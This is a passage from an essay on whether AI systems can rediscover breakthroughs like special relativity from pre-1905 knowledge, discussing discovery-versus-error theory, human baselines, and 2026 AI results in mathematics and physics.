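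Most of those attempts would contain wrong theories even if the model were capable. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, give a mathematical argument that a model which makes discoveries must also make errors in proportion. They consider statements that are absent from the training data but that the data make plausible. If a fraction γ of the plausible statements a model produces are true, it makes

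γ / (1 − γ)

discoveries for each error. With γ at one in ten, that is one discovery for every nine errors. A system that can check its ideas, by experiment or by proof, can discard many of the errors before anyone sees them.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also connect discovery with "monofacts", facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If many facts appear only once, there are probably many more true ones that the data missed altogether, and a well-calibrated model (one whose probabilities match how often things are true) leaves some probability for them. They derive an upper limit on the probability that the model produces a discovery, which is roughly

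β × (monofact rate + calibration error),

where β is the highest probability of being true that any of the plausible new statements has. With a monofact rate of 10%, a β of 20% and perfect calibration, the limit is 2%.

They tested the idea by training models to propose chemical formulas with chosen properties and DNA changes with chosen effects, then counting exact matches with results from after the models' cutoffs. Models trained on data with more monofacts made more discoveries. Each discovery was a single formula or sequence, which is a much smaller advance than a new concept of time.

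If the result carries over to physics, it is a problem for vintage models. Evans's plan to rewrite each old document in many ways would turn facts stated once into facts stated many times, because in this theory a paraphrase counts as the same fact. Rewriting might still help overall, because a model has to learn what the old physicists knew before it can go further, but developers would do well to compare training on a rewritten collection with training on the original.

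### The human baseline

Nearly every physicist of 1905 also failed the test. If 2,000 people had the training and the journals to follow the problem, and one of them took the final step, the human success rate would be 0.05%. A model with the same success rate per attempt would need about 6,000 attempts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

But most of those 2,000 physicists were working on something else. If only 20 were seriously working on the physics of moving bodies, the rate was 5%, and 59 attempts would be enough. The group of 20 is the fairer comparison if testers give the model the question, and the group of 2,000 is fairer if they give it only the literature. Both group sizes are illustrative. A physicist's attempt also took years, while a model's may take minutes. And 6,000 answers from one model are much more alike than answers from 6,000 physicists would be.

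Human experience also shows how much a hint can help. David Hilbert arrived at nearly the same equations for general relativity as Einstein in November 1915, but he had heard Einstein lecture on the problem in Göttingen that summer. If testers described Einstein's unfinished theory to a model, they would be giving it a similar hint, so its success would be comparable to Hilbert's rather than Einstein's.

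Given this baseline, a failure would not show that a system was worse at physics than human physicists are. A model that learned all the physics of 1904 and kept the ether would be in the same position as Lorentz, one of the best physicists of his time. Hassabis can still reasonably require more of AGI, since one human did find relativity.

### From one pass to other discoveries

Benrimoh and colleagues count a pass as strong evidence and a failure as inconclusive. They have since added that an AI's ability to rediscover past breakthroughs could be a sign that it will make future ones, citing the maxim that the past is the best predictor of the future.

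One pass is a small sample to predict from. A system that succeeds on only 5% of such problems has a 5% chance of passing a test with one target. A system would need a success rate of about 55% to have the same chance of passing five out of five, and about 74% for ten out of ten. This is a good reason to want the five or ten discoveries that Benrimoh and colleagues describe as extraordinary.

Historical targets also differ from open problems in having a known solution that somebody reached with the evidence available. Shalyt and colleagues consider whether physics has run out of simple, testable theories. They suggest that if AI systems could rediscover old theories, or find the laws of artificial worlds, but produced nothing comparable about the real world, the obstacle might be the remaining problems rather than the AI. Conversely, if current systems made major discoveries while vintage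 models kept failing, the cause would probably be the old text used to train the vintage models.

A pass in physics may not carry over to other fields. Einstein worked mainly from principles and a few known facts, whereas Darwin relied on years of observations of animals and plants. Benrimoh and colleagues would move the winning systems on to open problems, starting with mathematics and physics and then trying areas such as medicine and politics. Questions in medicine and politics may have several right answers, so the committee could not simply ask whether two theories are equivalent.

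Passing such a test would be fairly weak evidence that AI can originate new directions in AI research. In machine learning, the hard part is often deciding which published idea deserves expensive experiments, as the 2012 ImageNet contest showed. Rediscovering relativity would show that a system can question an assumption everyone shares, which could help in any field, but it would not show that the system can guess what will work at a larger scale.

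Failing to rediscover relativity would also be weak evidence, because an AI researcher can try an idea within hours and learn from the result. A more direct test would be whether a model with a cutoff of 2011 or 2016 could rediscover a later breakthrough in machine learning. In the experiments with recent papers, every model that Chen and colleagues tested did worse on machine learning than on physics, so those experiments give no sign that machine learning is easier to anticipate.

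A pass would count most directly against Zahavy's argument that language models cannot make Einstein's jump. A single clean success would be enough, because he argues that the jump is impossible for them.

### New results in mathematics

Researchers can also look at whatever current systems discover that is new to everyone. This avoids several rival explanations. The answer cannot have leaked from a later textbook, because no such textbook exists yet, and researchers can use the strongest models available.

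Mathematics has supplied most of this evidence in 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. For 42% there is a complete proof in the proof checker Lean. Only 21% are counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. The model used an average of about three hours of ordinary computing per result.

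The model was given about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on 9% and fully solved about 6%. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton complained that OpenAI had not explained how it chose the problems or how often the model failed. The overall rate covers the second point, but OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received on the others.

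The best-known result in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin region. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a human would get "an instant Fields Medal" for one of the release's proofs, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

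A proof of the full hypothesis followed on 20 November. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, recounts that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it while working with Claude, in four pages accompanied by 17 million lines of Lean. This proof is harder to use as evidence about AI than the October papers, because it is unclear which ideas in a joint proof came from the model.

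In December Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. An invariant subspace is a part of a space that an operation maps into itself. In a finite number of dimensions, every linear operation on complex numbers maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar must hold in Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space used in quantum physics. Claude constructed an operation whose only invariant subspaces are zero and the whole space. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof, ran it through three checking programs, and confirmed that the statement it proves matches the original problem (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

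The history of this proof is unusually well documented. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that Claude read a construction from one of OpenAI's October results on 5 November and had its proof on 14 November. OpenAI's model had solved an easier problem, about subspaces preserved by every operation that commutes with the given one. Both constructions use blocks, but OpenAI's keeps them apart with projections that commute with the operation, while Claude's links copies of the same block through small disturbances. Claude therefore started from a recent, closely related idea and changed an essential part of it.

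### Combinations or new concepts?

Mathematicians disagree about how original such work is. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers. Leech and colleagues are more doubtful about the zeta function proof. They quote a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality and note that the paper describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But they also quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who thought nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

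Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts, recognised a trick of his own in two of the model's solutions. The trick replaces a geometric shape with an object from a different branch of mathematics, and he had used it several times in unexpected places. He considers the two problems as far apart as they could be, and still called the solutions "deeply creative".

Special relativity would also look like a combination of known ideas by a strict enough standard, since Darrigol found nearly all its components in earlier work. Using known parts doesn't disqualify a discovery. Einstein's paper stood out because it changed the meaning of a basic concept, time, and physicists then used the new concept everywhere. In a few years, one could check whether the AI papers have had a similar effect by seeing whether mathematicians have adopted the papers' definitions or only cited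 their theorems.

The stronger reason for caution is that people had already supplied the concepts used to state the problems. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, written before the October release, Bessis (2026) describes one of his best theorems as shockingly easy to prove once the preliminary ideas are right. He agrees with the mathematician William Thurston that the product of mathematics is understanding rather than theorems. In response to OpenAI's release, Nicholas Williams pointed out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are. The October model was given its conjectures, whereas the hardest versions of the Einstein test require a system to find the problem.

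Shalyt and colleagues know of no AI discovery that introduced a new principle or framework, but they still credit AI with creativity. One of their examples is an OpenAI model that combined techniques from two fields to disprove a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. Another is an Anthropic model that found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The counterexample was hard to understand until mathematicians worked out its geometric meaning and generalised it, so people developed the concepts after the model had found the result.

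The 2026 results are strong evidence that AI can find proofs that experts had missed for decades. They are also much better evidence about current systems than any test of a small vintage model. They are weaker evidence that AI can do what Einstein did in 1905, because in nearly all of them the AI answered a question as people had already framed it.

### Why physics is different

Current models are also very good at calculations in physics. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test for which Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague collected 50 unpublished results, each of which would take a leading expert about a day. GPT-6 Astra appeared to get nearly 90% right. When they showed it the official solutions to the rest, it found errors in them, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

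Physicists had chosen all 50 problems. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, argues that the hardest part of physics is usually deciding which calculation matters. In 1983 Robert Laughlin explained the strange behaviour of electrons in a strong magnetic field by guessing a formula with the right symmetry, because no computer could handle so many interacting electrons. He later won a Nobel Prize for it. Estadão's *Físicos correm contra a IA para resolver mistérios do Universo* reports that researchers think machines still lack the "taste" for choosing worthwhile questions. Shalyt and colleagues suggest this is because physicists rarely write down how they choose, so models have little to learn from.

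A correct calculation may also fail to describe the real world. Чанг (2026), in *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*, a New York Times article in Russian translation, explains that neither people nor AI can make a major advance in physics by thought alone. Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute in Canada, says that theories have to be tested against nature, because a theory can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Nordström's theory of gravity was consistent but wrong.

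This makes new discoveries a slower source of evidence in physics than in mathematics. Steed (2026), in *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？*, reports that AI has not yet made a generally recognised major discovery in physics. A 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the nuclear forces, passed review, but physicists saw it as confirming what they already assumed. Researchers have also used GPT-6 Astra to develop a new proposal for quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics, but they cannot yet determine whether it is right by experiment or with a proof checker.

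Knowledge-cutoff tests are therefore most useful in physics, because physicists have already done the experiments that decide between the old theories.
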